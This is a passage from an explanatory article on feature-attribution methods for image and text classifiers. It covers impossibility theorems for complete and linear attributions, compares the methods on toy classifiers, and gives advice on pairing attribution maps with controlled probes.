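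But the simulated users followed different rules for the two methods. With LIME, they subtracted the weights of the distrusted words and checked whether the surrogate's prediction changed. With greedy removal, which gives no weights, they rejected a prediction if any distrusted word appeared in the list. A list of ten random words would include at least one distrusted word about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰), so this rule rejects most predictions with long lists, however accurate the lists are. The first test is therefore better evidence for LIME than the second.

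The correct answers in the second test also came from a probe. A user who already knew which words to distrust could delete them all, run the classifier once and get every answer right. LIME is more useful to someone who needs to see the influential words before deciding which ones to distrust.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues argue for direct tests in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). They prove that some of the most popular formal tools can do no better than guessing on many questions about a classifier.

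Their main theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the class score minus the average score over a baseline, which can be a single blank input or the whole training set. It is linear if, whenever the class score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole score. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

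The user wants to know how the score changes when one feature moves slightly, and has only the attributions to go on. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range that the user is asking about.
- The possible classifiers include ones that behave in any given way inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

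Suppose the user has to decide between two possibilities, for example that the score stays flat or that it rises. *Specificity* is the chance of recognising a flat score and *sensitivity* the chance of recognising a rising one, each for the classifier on which the user does worst. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin already reaches 1.

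The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with one feature. A complete method then has to give that feature the score at the actual input minus the average score over the baseline. Scores just beside the actual input don't affect this number. In the table, a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and the baseline is black, or 0.

| Classifier | Score at 0 | Score at 0.7 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 0.9 | Attribution |
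|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat near 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Rising | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Falling | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The attribution is 0.4 in all three rows, so it can't show whether a slightly brighter pixel would raise the score. Running the classifier at 0.7 and 0.9 distinguishes the three. One can extend the example to several features by adding up functions like these, because linearity ensures that each feature keeps its own attribution.

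People do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the result. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow in general.

The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, because they are not both complete and linear. It also doesn't cover occlusion or RISE, because their scores need not add up to the required total. The values of a class activation map do add up to the logit, but they belong to cells inside the network, not to input features. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient answers the question correctly if the change is small enough.

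Methods the theorem doesn't cover can still fail. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing one feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but not on images. But the image tests changed single pixels by up to a tenth of their range, so they provide little evidence about whether a map can find a large patch of snow.

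The theorem is also about the worst case, and trained networks may behave better than the worst possible network. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that even for a family of very simple formulas, the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the slope's sign at least a quarter of the time.

Repeated runs can do better because they measure the thing the user wants to know. Suppose the score changes by at most L for each unit of change in a feature, and the user wants to detect any effect of size ε when the feature changes by up to δ. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n runs at random points can give a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of

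1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%, though L is usually unknown in practice. For ten features that change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity of over 90% takes about 20,000 runs, because the pixels can change in so many combinations. But few people need to know about every combination. Testing whether the classifier needs the watermark takes one run per picture with the watermark removed, plus a control. This is why Bilodeau and colleagues stress defining the question before choosing a method.

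Two later results concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scoring whole groups can avoid this. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated and equally good models rank them differently, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. Averaging over several models gives a more stable ranking, but one that no longer separates the features within a correlated group. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to learn which features matter in the world, but less so for someone checking one classifier.

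### All the methods on the toy classifiers

The table shows the results for the toy classifier f, for which either a or b is enough, and for g, which requires both. Every numerical method except RISE gives the irrelevant part c a score of 0.

| Method | Result for a and b in f | Result for a and b in g |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: remove one of them | Score falls by 0 | Score falls by 0.8 |
| Probe: remove both | Score falls by 0.8 | Score falls by 0.8 |
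| Occlusion | 0 each | 0.8 each |
| Plain gradient and SmoothGrad | 0 each | 0.8 each |
| LIME, kernel width approaching 0 | 0 each | 0.8 each |
| LIME, all copies weighted equally | 0.4 each | 0.4 each |
| RISE | 0.9 each (c gets 0.7) | 0.5 each (c gets 0.3) |
| Debiased RISE | 0.4 each | 0.4 each |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.4 each | 0.4 each |
| Integrated gradients, all parts absent in the baseline | 0.4 each | 0.4 each |
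| Total Sobol index | 0.67 each | 0.67 each |
| Class activation map | 4.4 each | 4.4 each |
| SPEX, applied to the class score | 0.2 each, −0.2 for the pair | 0.2 each, 0.2 for the pair |
| Greedy removal | Lists both, and sometimes c | Lists one of them |
| Deletion game, small penalty | Removes both | Removes one of them |
| Preservation game, small penalty | Keeps one of them | Keeps both |

The class activation map is for the network described earlier, whose probabilities are close to f. Raising the rival class's logit from 2.2 to 6.6 brings those probabilities close to g without changing the map.

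Most of the tools that find the redundant pair in f give the same answer for g. Removing a alone, b alone and then both together distinguishes f from g in three extra runs, but the tester has to suspect a and b first. An input with 50 parts has 1,225 pairs, so SPEX or the deletion game is more practical than trying them all by hand.

### When to use which

Probing is usually better when someone already has a specific guess, and a formal tool is usually better when they don't know where to look. The table gives more specific suggestions.

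| Situation | What to try first |
|---|---|
| A particular cue is under suspicion | A probe with a control edit |
| No guess yet, outputs only | Occlusion or RISE on several inputs, with more than one fill |
| No guess yet, access to the network's internals | Grad-CAM on many inputs, if it suits the type of network |
| The property is a colour, a tone or the order of words | A probe |
| Several parts may be able to replace each other | Removing them together, or a search for sets of parts |
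| Only the label is visible | A probe on many inputs, or ReX for a single picture |
| A long prompt with many sources | ContextCite, then deleting the highest-ranked sources |
| A claim about the classifier's general behaviour | A probe on many inputs by a fixed rule |

The choice of method can depend on how many times the classifier can be run. The probe with 100 snowy photographs takes 300 runs, one for each original, edit and control. That isn't enough for one occlusion map with 441 positions or a RISE map with 4,000 masks. Grad-CAM needs far fewer runs. Human effort may be a bigger constraint than computing, though. Making 100 edits by hand, at one to three minutes each, takes roughly two to five hours, whereas a mapping tool can run unattended overnight.

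The choice of method depends on the kind of property being tested, because a map can mark only a place in the input. *Signal or noise?*, a study of classifiers for heart traces, points out that when a map highlights the T-wave, a part of the trace, the classifier may be using the wave's height, shape or timing. Changing each of these separately would test which one the classifier uses, just as recolouring a photograph tests whether a classifier relies on sepia tones.

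Maps are better for comparing many inputs or classifiers by the same method. They also leave the tester less room to choose edits that support a favourite theory, although the tester still has to choose settings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends publishing the assumptions behind an attribution along with the heat map. A tester using a probe can do the equivalent by publishing the guess, the editing rule and every edit tried, including those that had no effect.

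Neither approach shows whether a feature is sensible to use. A classifier that judges the colour of a sheep's fleece might use the brightness of the sky to correct for the camera's exposure. The sky would then affect the class score although it is unrelated to the animal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give weight to features of this kind, and that counterfactual explanations, which are based on changed inputs, do too. That weight correctly describes the classifier, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the classifier takes a bright sky as a sign of a particular animal.

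### From a map to a probe

The two approaches work well together, with a map to suggest a guess and a probe to test it. Fong and Vedaldi did this when their map marked the spoon instead of the chocolate sauce and they then hid each in turn. For the classifier that sees wolves in snow, a fuller version might go like this:

1. Set aside 100 photographs for the test, and use 20 others to look for ideas.
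2. Make maps of the 20, using at least two fills if the tool needs one, and note which regions stand out repeatedly. With 441 positions and two fills, occlusion takes about 17,700 runs.
3. List the properties of those regions that could matter. If the maps mark the snow, the classifier may be using its brightness, its texture or its position at the bottom of the picture.
4. Write an editing rule for each property and a control of equal size. Darkening the snow tests its brightness, for instance, and darkening an equally large area elsewhere could be the control.
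5. Apply the edits to the 100 new photographs and compare each with its control. With three guesses, divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by three.
6. Add the suspected cue to photographs of huskies without snow and see whether the label changes to "wolf".

Testing on new photographs matters because some regions stand out on a map by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise formed guesses from only 1% to 2% of their inputs, then tested each guess on hundreds or thousands.

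If a map marks the snow but replacing the snow has no effect, the map may reflect the fill value used to make it. The classifier may also be able to rely on something else in place of the snow, such as a pale sky, so the next probe should change both at once. If the label then changes to "husky", either snow or sky was enough for the original label, just as either dog was enough in the toy photograph.
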